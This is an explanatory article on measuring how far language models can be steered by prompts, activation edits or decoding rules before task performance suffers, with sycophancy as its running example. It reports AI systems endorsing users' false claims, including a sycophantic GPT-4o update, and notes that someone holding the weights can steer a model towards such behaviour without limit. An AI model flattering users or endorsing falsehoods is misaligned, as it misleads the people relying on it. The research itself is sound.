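# Measuring how far a language model can be steered before its task performance suffers

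## The three ways to steer a model and the terms used to measure them

Steering a language model means changing how it responds without retraining it. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot might want it to sound more formal or to stop agreeing with whatever the customer believes. Retraining could do either, but it takes time and money and must be repeated for each new change. Steering leaves the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training sets) as they are and instead adds text to the prompt, edits the model's internal activations while it runs, or changes the rule for choosing its words. All such changes together make up the *instruction layer*. The same model on the same inputs without that layer is the *unsteered model*, which is the baseline for every measurement.

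*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" more broadly, to include changes to a model's weights as well as control of its input, internal state and output. Only the last three apply to a model already in service, whose weights are fixed.

Steering can also damage the model. An assistant steered strongly enough to stop flattering its users may start contradicting them when they are right, or get more exam questions wrong. We therefore have to decide how much damage is acceptable before we can say how far a model can be steered.

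Sycophancy is a good running example. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user seems to believe it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. A deployer can intervene at several points in the model's computation to reduce sycophancy. Locating those points requires a rough understanding of how a model produces text.

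### From text to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, in which the model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The four small open models that Raj (2026) tested in *How Far Can You Steer?* use vectors of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers and have 28 or 32 layers.

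Each layer does two things. An attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the result at each position separately. Both *add* their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and its value at a given layer and position a hidden state, or activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$:

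$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A decoding rule picks a token from these probabilities, the model appends it to the text, and the whole process repeats.

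Suppose a user writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?" For simplicity, assume the model's reply can start only with "Yes" or "No", with logits of 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 73% for "Yes" and 27% for "No". Steering has to make "No" the more likely answer, ideally without changing the probabilities when a user says Canberra instead.

### Changing the input

A prompt changes the model's input. The deployer usually writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. In Miehling and colleagues' notation, the model $p_\theta$ is unchanged but runs on $\sigma(x)$ instead of the user's text $x$. Through attention, the added words can alter every hidden state that follows them, and therefore the logits for "Yes" and "No".

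Changing the system prompt is the quickest of the methods to apply. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on the Sunday night after the release to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous model the next day, which took around 24 hours.

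An instruction's effect is hard to predict from its wording. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the system prompt "You think for yourself and are always truthful." On 50 multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) covers disputes in which one party is the user. A plain instruction against sycophancy had little effect on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a significant bias against the user.

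A prompt has no built-in setting for *steering strength*, the size of the intervention. A deployer can add more constraints and use their number as a proxy, but the fifth constraint may not have as much effect as the first.

### Changing the hidden state

Activation steering goes around the words and edits the residual stream directly. At a chosen layer, software intercepts the hidden state $h$ and replaces it with

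$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activations associated with a behaviour. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it.

Panickssery and colleagues get $v$ from contrasting pairs. Take a question in which the user states an opinion and then offers two answers, A and B, one of which matches that opinion. Make two copies, and append the letter of the sycophantic answer to one copy and the letter of the opposite answer to the other. Run the model on both, record the hidden state at the answer letter, and subtract the second from the first. Then do the same for many questions (1,000 in the case of sycophancy) and average the differences:

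$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The two copies differ only in the last letter, so the subtraction removes the subject, the phrasing and the user's biography. Averaging cancels the letter itself only if the sycophantic answer is A about as often as B. The remainder should be what sycophantic answers have in common.

The deployer in the running example wants less of that, so $\alpha$ is negative. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with $\alpha = 2$. With $\alpha = -2$, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. On the 50 multiple-choice questions, $\alpha = -1$ lowered the 13B model's score from 0.63 to 0.56, a bigger drop than the system prompt achieved. Using both lowered it to 0.55. Oddly, $\alpha = +1$ also lowered the score, to 0.60, rather than raising it.

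One reason to expect such unevenness is that the edited hidden state passes through all the remaining layers, which are not linear, so doubling $\alpha$ need not double the effect. Values of $\alpha$ are also not directly comparable across layers or models, so comparisons need a common scale, such as the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered output distributions.

A second complication is that the vector may capture more than its name suggests. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering with a direction of this averaged-difference type reduced agreement with factually correct statements as well as sycophantic agreement. The model's activations did separate the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. In the running example, the model would also disagree with the user who correctly says Canberra.

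In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) try to get a cleaner signal by using seven levels of sycophancy instead of pairs. They have the model rewrite each answer step by step into more and less sycophantic versions, and keep only the internal features whose average activity never falls as the level moves away from neutral in one direction. Even when a system prompt asked for a neutral level of sycophancy, the answers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct leaned sycophantic. This suggests that an unsteered model, though useful as a reference point, may be a poor ideal.

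### Changing the choice of words

Decoding-time control waits until the model has produced its logits. One version changes the probabilities themselves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, whose models answer questions about images, first rewrite the user's leading question in neutral terms. They then run the model on both versions and combine the logits:

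$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{neutral}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{leading}}$$

In the Australia example, the leading question gave "Yes" a logit of 2 and "No" a logit of 1. If the neutral question, "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", gives "Yes" 0.5 and "No" 1.5, then at $\alpha = 0$ the model answers the neutral question and "No" has a 73% chance. At $\alpha = 1$, the combined logits are −1 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", which raises the chance of "No" to 95%. The formula treats the difference between the two sets of logits as the user's influence and shifts the neutral logits in the opposite direction. Because a large shift could also promote words that make no sense in context, Zhao and colleagues add a filter that removes implausible tokens.

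*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to system prompts. The method computes logits under the deployer's prompt and under a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant", then amplifies the difference by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary prompting, and raising $\alpha$ strengthens the prompt's effect. To reduce sycophancy, one might contrast a prompt for candid answers with a prompt for flattering ones.

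The other version selects among finished answers without changing the model's probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a separate scoring model rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. N acts as the steering strength. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the procedure weights each answer by its reward quantile (its rank among possible answers, from 0 to 1) raised to the power N − 1. A top-ranked answer therefore counts eight times as much as a median one when N = 4, and 128 times as much when N = 8.

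Whether this helps depends on the scorer. If sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the top scores, a larger N makes the assistant more sycophantic. To address this, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes a scorer that subtracts points for sycophancy. Selecting answers with this scorer reduced sycophancy faster than selecting with the original one.

### Effect, loss and the budget between them

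The *behavioural effect* of steering is the change in the behaviour it targets, relative to the unsteered model. In the running example, this is the drop in how often the assistant endorses a user's false claim. *Capability loss* is the fall in performance, relative to the unsteered model, on tasks the deployer wanted to leave unaffected.

The steering effect and the model's other performance need separate measurements because increasing the first often reduces the second. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that when activation steering succeeded in bringing a concept into a model's text, it came with a significant loss of fluency and instruction following. Panickssery and colleagues found a smaller trade-off. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the 13B model's sycophancy score by seven points. At the neighbouring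 layer, the same subtraction lowered the average probability of a correct answer on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from 0.63 to 0.58. They regard the effect on MMLU as insignificant, but it would be too large for a deployer who could accept a drop of only 0.03.

Capability loss is one kind of *side effect*, meaning any unintended change, including changes in fluency or safety behaviour. Some side effects are easy to miss. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopt an answer suggested by a user with how often they adopt one from a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer far less often (27% against 98%), including when the source was right. Prompts and steering vectors meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. An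 ordinary exam would not detect this resistance to suggested answers, because its questions don't contain any.

The remaining terms are easiest to see with numbers. Those below are invented.

| Steering strength | False claims endorsed | Behavioural effect (points) | Task accuracy | Capability loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60% | – | 80% | – |
| 1 | 52% | 8 | 79.5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 17 | 79% | 1 |
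| 3 | 35% | 25 | 77.5% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 29% | 31 | 75% | 5 |
| 5 | 33% | 27 | 66% | 14 |

The *trade-off curve* plots the behavioural effect against the capability loss, with one dot per strength. The first 17 points of effect come with a one-point loss of accuracy, and the next 14 with a four-point loss. Strength 5 produces a smaller effect than strength 4 and a larger capability loss. This also happens in practice. When Miehling and colleagues increased the strength of a method that makes a model attend more to its instructions, response quality fell, and past a certain strength so did instruction following, which the method was supposed to improve.

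The *capability limit*, written ε, is the largest capability loss that the deployer will accept, in percentage points. The *steerability budget* is the largest behavioural effect obtainable within that limit. If $E(s)$ is the effect at strength $s$ and $L(s)$ the loss, then

$$\text{budget}(\varepsilon) = \max\{E(s) : L(s) \le \varepsilon\}$$

With ε = 3, strengths 1 to 3 qualify and the budget is 25 points. With ε = 1 it shrinks to 17, and with ε = 5 it grows to 31. A steerability budget is therefore meaningless unless the report states ε and the tasks used to measure accuracy. The table gives exact figures, but real scores come from finite samples, so a sound selection procedure has to allow for sampling error.

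The *operating point* is the setting that the deployer picks and holds fixed. It does not have to be at the edge of the budget. The *safety margin* is the distance between the operating point and the setting at which the loss exceeds the limit. With ε = 3, the loss exceeds the limit somewhere between strengths 3 and 4, so a deployer who chooses strength 2 has a margin of between one and two steps. That choice gives up eight points of behavioural effect (17 instead of 25).

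The same columns can be used to compare methods fairly. If a prompt also achieved 25 points of effect but lost only one point of accuracy, it would beat the vector at strength 3, regardless of how their strength settings compared. Comparing methods at equal effect is called a *matched-effect comparison*.

### Two meanings of "how steerable is it?"

Everything so far concerns a deployer who wants the model to keep working. Steerability can also mean how far anyone, including someone with bad intentions, could push the model. The two can differ widely, because an attacker who wants one dangerous output has no reason to care if the model's task performance suffers, and so is not constrained by ε.

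The three methods also require different levels of access to the model. An ordinary user can only write prompts. Dong and colleagues' method needs the model's logits, so they tested it on models with public weights, and activation steering needs the hidden states. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use all three methods, and can steer the model towards a behavior or away from it. In Raj's tests of free-form answers, a blinded AI judge rated sycophancy from 0 to 4. The average was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when the vector pushed against sycophancy and 2.77 when it pushed towards it. A large steerability budget allows more control over a model, but whether that improves safety depends on who is steering.

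A deployer can answer their question by measuring accuracy under longer prompts, larger multipliers and heavier decoding weights, by searching for the strongest setting within ε, or by using the safety margin, which protects the deployer's tasks from the deployer's own steering. Raj cautions that even then, staying within the capability limits does not guarantee safe deployment.

Answering the attacker's question means searching for the largest effect at any strength, through every route the attacker has, with no limit on how much capability the model loses. Panickssery and colleagues propose using steering vectors to check quickly whether training has removed an unwanted behaviour or only hidden it. They suggest that failing to trigger the behaviour with small internal edits could be a stronger guarantee than ordinary testing gives. That may be so, but a failed search shows only that these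 particular edits did not work, and the largest effect found so far is a lower bound on what a better attack might achieve.

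## Putting steering strength on a comparable scale

The multiplier α scales the steering vector, but the same α can be large for one model and negligible for another. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four open models of similar size and recorded the average length (Euclidean norm) of the hidden state at the steered layer. This norm was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma needed a range of α values roughly ten times as wide as the other models did, so Bhandari and Wade left it out of their sentiment experiments.

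### Strength relative to the hidden state

The size of a push matters only in relation to the hidden state because of a step called normalisation. Each attention and feed-forward block first rescales the vector it reads to a standard length. Leaving out some learned adjustments, this step is $N(h) = h/\lVert h\rVert$, so multiplying the whole vector by a constant makes no difference to the result. For any positive number $r$, therefore,

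$$N(h + \alpha v) = N\!\left(\frac{h}{r} + \frac{\alpha v}{r}\right)$$

If $r$ is the mean length of the unsteered hidden state at that layer, the first term on the right has a length of about 1. The length of the second term is the *relative strength*:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v\rVert}{r}$$

Raj uses this ratio to compare layers and models, and estimates $r$ from unsteered runs on calibration data. Vectors for different behaviours also differ in length, so Raj first rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length. At that layer, α = 1 then adds a vector of the same length for sycophancy as for refusal.

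With Bhandari and Wade's averages for $r$, a steering vector of length 5 at α = 1 gives η = 5/9.4 = 0.53 in Llama and 5/267.1 = 0.019 in Qwen. Each model needs its own vector of this length because their hidden states have different numbers of entries. If the vector is at right angles to the hidden state, adding it turns the state by 28 degrees in Llama and by about one degree in Qwen. The last column of the table gives the length required for η = 0.20, the fixed value in one of Raj's experiments.

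| Model | Mean length $r$ | η for a push of length 5 | Length needed for η = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 0.019 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 0.012 | 81 |

The same η can still disturb some models much more than others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scaled each push to the length of the hidden state it was added to. A relative strength of 0.1 worked as a reference setting in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In Gemma-3-12B, the same strength disturbed predictions on unrelated text about 100 times as much, so they used 0.01 there. Gemma's hidden states at that layer had a length of about 40,000, compared with 10 and 40 in the other two models. Bhandari and Wade cite earlier research that may explain the difference, in which a few entries of the hidden state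 were orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such entries would dominate $r$ even if the steering vector barely changed them.

η also doesn't account for how many tokens are steered. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) treat this duration as a second setting alongside strength. They derive conditions under which strong steering at one position has approximately the same effect on attention as weaker steering at several. Steering one token at an η of 0.20 is a different intervention from steering every token at that strength, so reports of steering strength should include the number of tokens steered.

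### KL divergence as a shared scale

Prompts, activation edits and decoding rules all change the probabilities of the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that change directly. With $p_0$ for the unsteered probabilities and $p_s$ for the steered ones,

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_i p_0(i)\,\ln\frac{p_0(i)}{p_s(i)}$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. In the Australia example, the unsteered model answers "Yes" with a probability of 73% and "No" with 27%. If steering changes these to 63% and 37%, the divergence is

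$$0.73\ln\frac{0.73}{0.63} + 0.27\ln\frac{0.27}{0.37} \approx 0.022 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the probabilities, so that "No" has 73%, gives a KL divergence of about 0.46 nats. The deployer wants that change, so a KL measure of steering strength should use prompts unrelated to the target behaviour.

One can estimate it by running the model on each unrelated prompt with and without the instruction layer, converting both sets of logits into probabilities, computing the sum over the whole vocabulary and averaging over the prompts. Sadeghi and Becker did this for the next token after 200 sentences from Wikipedia articles. Feeding both versions the same continuation and comparing them at every position extends the estimate to more than one token. When the instruction layer is a system prompt, the two inputs differ only by that prompt. The procedure needs the model's full logits, so a deployer whose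 provider returns only text cannot use it.

If a decoding rule bans a token by setting its probability to zero, and the unsteered model would sometimes have chosen that token, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Reversing the roles of $p_0$ and $p_s$ avoids this, but the two directions generally give different numbers, so a comparison should use the same direction throughout. Best-of-N sampling selects whole answers, so its divergence also applies to whole answers.

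For small pushes, KL grows with the square of the steering strength α, so doubling α roughly quadruples KL. Sadeghi and Becker used this to compare steering directions at equal KL. They measured KL at a few strengths and interpolated using its square root, which rises roughly linearly with α.

KL can also be used to set the steering strength. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which applies steering to language-model agents, sets a KL threshold instead of a fixed α. The paper describes trying several strengths and keeping the largest one for which the next-token distribution stays within the threshold. Steering is therefore weaker wherever a stronger setting would change the prediction too much.

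### What a KL figure guarantees

For answers one token long, KL limits how far a task score can fall. Let $f(i)$ be the score for answering with token $i$, somewhere between 0 and 1. In a multiple-choice exam it would be 1 for the correct letter and 0 for everything else. Steering changes the average score by

$$\sum_i \big(p_s(i) - p_0(i)\big) f(i)$$

The fall is largest when every token that loses probability scores 1 and every token that gains scores 0. Even then it equals only the total probability that has moved from some tokens to others, which is known as the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds this distance:

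$$|\text{change in score}| \;\le\; \text{total variation} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}}{2}}$$

At 0.02 nats the score can change by at most √0.01 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. The actual change can be close to this bound. In the example above, 0.022 nats allowed a change of just under 11 points, and the probability of "Yes" fell by 10. The bound also holds for a whole exam if KL is averaged over the exam's questions. To guarantee a loss of no more than three points, a deployer would need to keep the average KL at or below 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 nats.

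The bound applies only if the KL is measured on the exam questions themselves. KL measured on Wikipedia sentences doesn't limit how much an exam score can change, and Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal KL on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of a task. The bound also assumes that the model samples its answers from its probabilities, but many tests take the most likely answer every time. On such a test, if steering moves a correct answer from 51% to 49% and its only rival from 49% to 51%, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the score on that question drops from 1 to 0.

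The guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer. By the chain rule for KL, the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) separates two ways a push at one token affects this sum. The push changes that token's distribution, and it also changes what the model is likely to write afterwards, which changes the divergence at later positions.

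Suppose the average is 0.01 nats per token, half the amount in the one-token case. Over 200 tokens it adds up to 2 nats, and

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2}} = 1$$

A score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is now uninformative. An inequality that is tighter for large divergences gives a bound of 0.93, which is little more useful. To keep the ten-point guarantee over 200 tokens, the deployer would need to limit the divergence from steering to 0.0001 nats per token.

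An answer can still be good at a KL divergence of 2 nats, because all of the divergence might come from writing "can't" instead of "cannot". For long answers, KL can still put different interventions on one scale, but capability loss has to be measured with tests.

### Finding a dial for prompts

Zhu and Zhu point out that a prompt works through discrete tokens, so there is no setting halfway between "be candid" and "be very candid". Plotting a trade-off curve for prompts therefore requires a substitute for a continuous strength setting.

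The number of constraints is the easiest measure of steering strength to report and reproduce, but some constraints change the model's behavior more than others. "Reply in English" changes almost nothing for users who already write in English, while "check every claim before agreeing with it" may affect most answers. Adding the same five constraints in a different order will also produce a different curve. Averaging over several orders would help, but the horizontal axis would still be meaningful only for that set of constraints.

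A more basic problem with intensity of wording is that a model may not respond to prompts in the order people would rank them. People will agree that "avoid flattery" is weaker than "never flatter the user under any circumstances", but the first could still reduce flattery more. In Bohacek and colleagues' experiment, even a prompt for a neutral level of sycophancy did not produce neutral answers. The deployer has to measure the outputs to establish the order, and may as well use those measurements as the scale.

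Measured KL puts prompts, steering vectors and decoding rules on the same scale, and it is the best of the three measures for comparing methods. It can still mislead, especially when measured only at the first token. If a prompt requires every answer to begin with "Certainly" and raises that word's probability from 1% to 99%, the divergence at the first token is about 4.5 nats, although the rest of the answer may be as good as before. A prompt that requires a disclaimer at the end alters every answer but leaves the first token almost unchanged, so KL at that token understates its effect. Measuring over a longer stretch of text reduces both distortions. If the model's logits are available, Dong and colleagues' method of amplifying a system prompt provides an adjustable α for prompts too, and measuring the resulting KL places that α on the common scale.

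### Why equal lengths have unequal effects

Even within one model, two pushes of the same length can change the output by very different amounts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, give a formula for the difference. For a small push $\delta$ to the hidden state,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^{\top} H J$$

The matrix $J$ maps a small change at the steered layer to the resulting change at the final layer. The Fisher information $H$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change at the final layer.

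With only two possible tokens, the formula reduces to ½p(1 − p)(Δz)², where p is the probability of one token and Δz is the change in the gap between their logits. Going from 73% "Yes" to 63% narrows the gap by about 0.46, and the formula gives 0.021 nats, close to the exact value of 0.022. If the model had been 99% sure of "Yes", the same change in the gap would have produced only about 0.001 nats. The same change therefore produces a larger KL on prompts where the model is undecided, so a KL figure depends on the mix of prompts used to measure it.

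Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Sensitivity fell by more than a factor of a million between the most sensitive directions and those ranked a few hundred places lower, but ordinary length weights all these directions equally.

Their method uses $G$ to choose a direction that achieves a given change in the target concept with the least disturbance elsewhere. For the same change in the target concept, the averaged-difference vectors from the previous section disturbed unrelated predictions more, by a median factor of 1.4 on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 on Qwen3-8B, though they did better in about three cases out of ten. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, including $G$ made no significant difference. All three concepts were verb endings, such as changing "run" to "runs", which are very different from sycophancy.

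The Fisher-based distance is more useful for explaining an intervention's strength than for replacing KL as the measure of it. Computing the distance takes a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model per case, while measuring KL directly takes two. The extra computation is easier to justify when choosing which direction to steer in.

### Controls matched by length and by KL

A drop in sycophancy after steering could come from the particular vector or simply from disturbing the model. To find out which, researchers compare the vector with random directions of the same strength, and the result depends on how they define equal strength.

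Matching by norm gives the random direction the same length and α as the steering vector. This is simple, but a random direction of equal length might barely affect the output, in which case beating it proves little. Matching by off-target KL makes the test harder. Raj measured how far each steering vector moved the next-token distribution on 48 prompts, eight from each of the six behaviours the vector was not meant to change. Raj then adjusted the random direction's multiplier until its KL was within 10% of the steering vector's.

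In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) scaled every direction to a KL divergence of between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, measured over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. They chose each multiplier using only those prompts, so they could not tune it to the behavioural result. They then compared an anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen3-14B with 960 other directions at the same KL, scoring each by the difference in logits between two answers.

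The vector raised this score by 4.23. The 320 random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, and none matched the vector. Directions with a cosine similarity of around 0.3 to the vector raised it by 3.07, or 73% as much, while those pointing nearly the opposite way lowered it by 3.40. Disturbances of the same size, as measured by KL, can therefore have very different effects on behaviour. The comparison also supports only a modest claim for the vector, because many directions that only loosely resemble it work almost as well.

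Matching on neutral prompts cannot reveal every side effect either. Luo and colleagues tested frozen vectors from Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. They scored each model in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three fell when the user was right. The vectors may simply have made the models contradict users, even when the users were right. Neutral prompts would not reveal this because they contain no opinions to contradict.

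Luo and colleagues add that a comparison at one KL value does not justify extrapolating the outcome to other strengths.

### When more strength produces a different behaviour

All these scales measure the size of an intervention, but a larger intervention does not necessarily produce more of the same behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single steering vector that steers for a different task at each of four lengths, and only for that task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Increasing α on this vector replaces the first behaviour with another instead of intensifying it.

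In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each worked for their own task and added them. The sum steered the model toward a third, unrelated task. Someone who adds a vector for formality to one against sycophancy therefore cannot assume that the result will be formal and candid.

Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for exactly these properties. One could object that averaged-difference vectors are more natural and would behave better. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that optimised vectors steer better. The experiments prove that such vectors exist, which refutes a general rule, but they don't show how often an ordinary vector changes behaviour in this way.

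Evidence on ordinary vectors suggests milder irregularities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) tested averaged-difference vectors on eleven models. As α grew, the target concept mostly became more frequent in the output, but the probabilities of most individual words rose and then fell. In some ranges of α, punctuation displaced words related to the concept.

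Very large values of α have a more predictable result. The scaled steering vector is so much larger than the original hidden state that only the steering vector's direction remains after normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then no longer depends on the prompt. With a sycophancy vector at α = 200, the most likely next words included flattering terms unrelated to the prompt, such as "brilliant" and "admiring".

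Deployers should therefore test every strength they might use, including the weaker ones. Reducing α from 3 to 2 for a safety margin will usually make the intervention milder, but measurements at 3 don't show how the model behaves at 2.

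## Measuring the intended change and the unintended losses

At each steering strength, a deployer has to measure how much the target behaviour changed and how much performance the model lost on other tasks. Either measurement can be misleading. A sycophancy score may improve because the steering vector makes the model more likely to answer B, and an exam score may hold steady because the steering barely affects that particular exam.

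### Scoring the intended change

The measure that takes the least work is the probability of an answer option. The tester gives the model a question with lettered answers and compares the probability of each letter with and without steering. Each measurement takes one pass through the model, and nobody has to interpret any text. Panickssery and colleagues averaged such probabilities to score sycophancy in Llama 2.

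A steering vector can favour an answer letter rather than the meaning assigned to it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built steering vectors from examples in which A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, but the vectors mostly kept favouring the old letters.

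With the original letters, steering added 4.63 to the gap in log-likelihood between the target answer and the answer it steered away from. Under the five reassignments, the gap between the old letters still grew by 3.00 to 4.13. The gap between the intended meanings changed by −0.97 to 2.18, and in two of the five cases the model moved away from the intended answer. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with digits did not remove the problem, nor did shuffling the rows. But on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

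Shuffling the answer letters both when building the vector and when testing it is a simple precaution. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) puts the two answers to each question in random order and averages the results over three such orderings. Even with shuffling, multiple-choice gains do not always carry over to free text. However, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that averaged-difference vectors did well compared with other methods in both settings.

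A tester can score free-text answers with a classifier, a small model trained to assign labels. Bhandari and Wade used one that marks each answer as negative, neutral or positive. Classifiers are fast and give the same result every time, but they also assign a label to gibberish. A program can measure a few behaviours, such as answer length, without a model.

Sycophancy is harder to classify because it depends on whether the user's claim is true. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, a larger language model that scores each answer against written criteria. Judge models make mistakes, so their scores need checking against human ratings. Strong steering often produces nonsense, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a judge model scoring hallucination may count nonsense as hallucination. The behavioural score then rises just as the steering stops working, so a separate coherence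 score is needed alongside it.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of scorer. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tests anti-sycophancy steering on leading claims from users and on prompts that give the model nothing to disagree with. Disagreement should rise on the first set and stay low on the second. A test of sycophancy also needs a third set in which the user is right, since neither of these covers that case.

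### Correcting for where a model starts

A model that already shows a behaviour 95% of the time cannot show it ten percentage points more often. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that accounts for this starting point. Some of the same researchers later produced *AI Steerability 360*.

Their benchmark covers personality traits, political views and similar characteristics. To steer a model towards conscientiousness, they put *k* statements in the system prompt as principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." They use *k* as the steering strength. They then show the model other statements and ask whether it would say them, yes or no. Some of these statements fit the trait and others oppose it, which offsets any general preference for "yes".

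The answers give an estimate of how likely the model is to display the trait. Miehling and colleagues express the estimate as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as more answers come in. Let $p$ be the curve for the unsteered model and $p_k^+$ the curve after steering with *k* positive statements. Let $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ be the curves the model would have if every answer went in the positive or the negative direction. The steerability indices are

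$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p,\hat p^+) - W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}, \qquad \gamma_k^- = \frac{W(p,\hat p^-) - W(p_k^-,\hat p^-)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one curve into the other. Each numerator is the distance to the extreme before steering minus the distance after steering. A negative index means the model moved away from the extreme.

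For a simple example, treat each curve as a single number, so that $W$ is just the difference, and put the extremes at 0 and 1. A model starts at 0.70 for agreeableness. Positive steering raises it to 0.85 and negative steering lowers it to 0.30. Then

$$\gamma^+ = 0.30 - 0.15 = 0.15, \qquad \gamma^- = 0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40$$

Steering used nearly the same share of the available room in each direction, 50% upwards and 57% downwards. The model looks much more steerable downwards because it had 0.70 of room below it and only 0.30 above. The indices divide the change from the baseline by the whole range, so they don't adjust for how much room the baseline leaves. A low index can mean that the model resists steering or that it was already close to the extreme. Reporting the unsteered score next to the index lets readers tell which.

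On the benchmark, a single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative direction. IBM's Granite 7B moved by 0.05 and 0.16. Miehling and colleagues conclude that the six models they tested tend to be easier to steer negatively. However, some of the asymmetry in Llama's results comes from where it started. To move down by 0.56 on average, it had to start at an average of roughly 0.56 or higher, which left room to move up by at most about 0.44.

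### Movement in directions nobody requested

An index for one trait cannot show what happened to the others. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) ask models to rewrite texts and use fixed formulas to score four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They scale each score to run from 0 to 1, so that any text can be treated as a point in a four-dimensional space.

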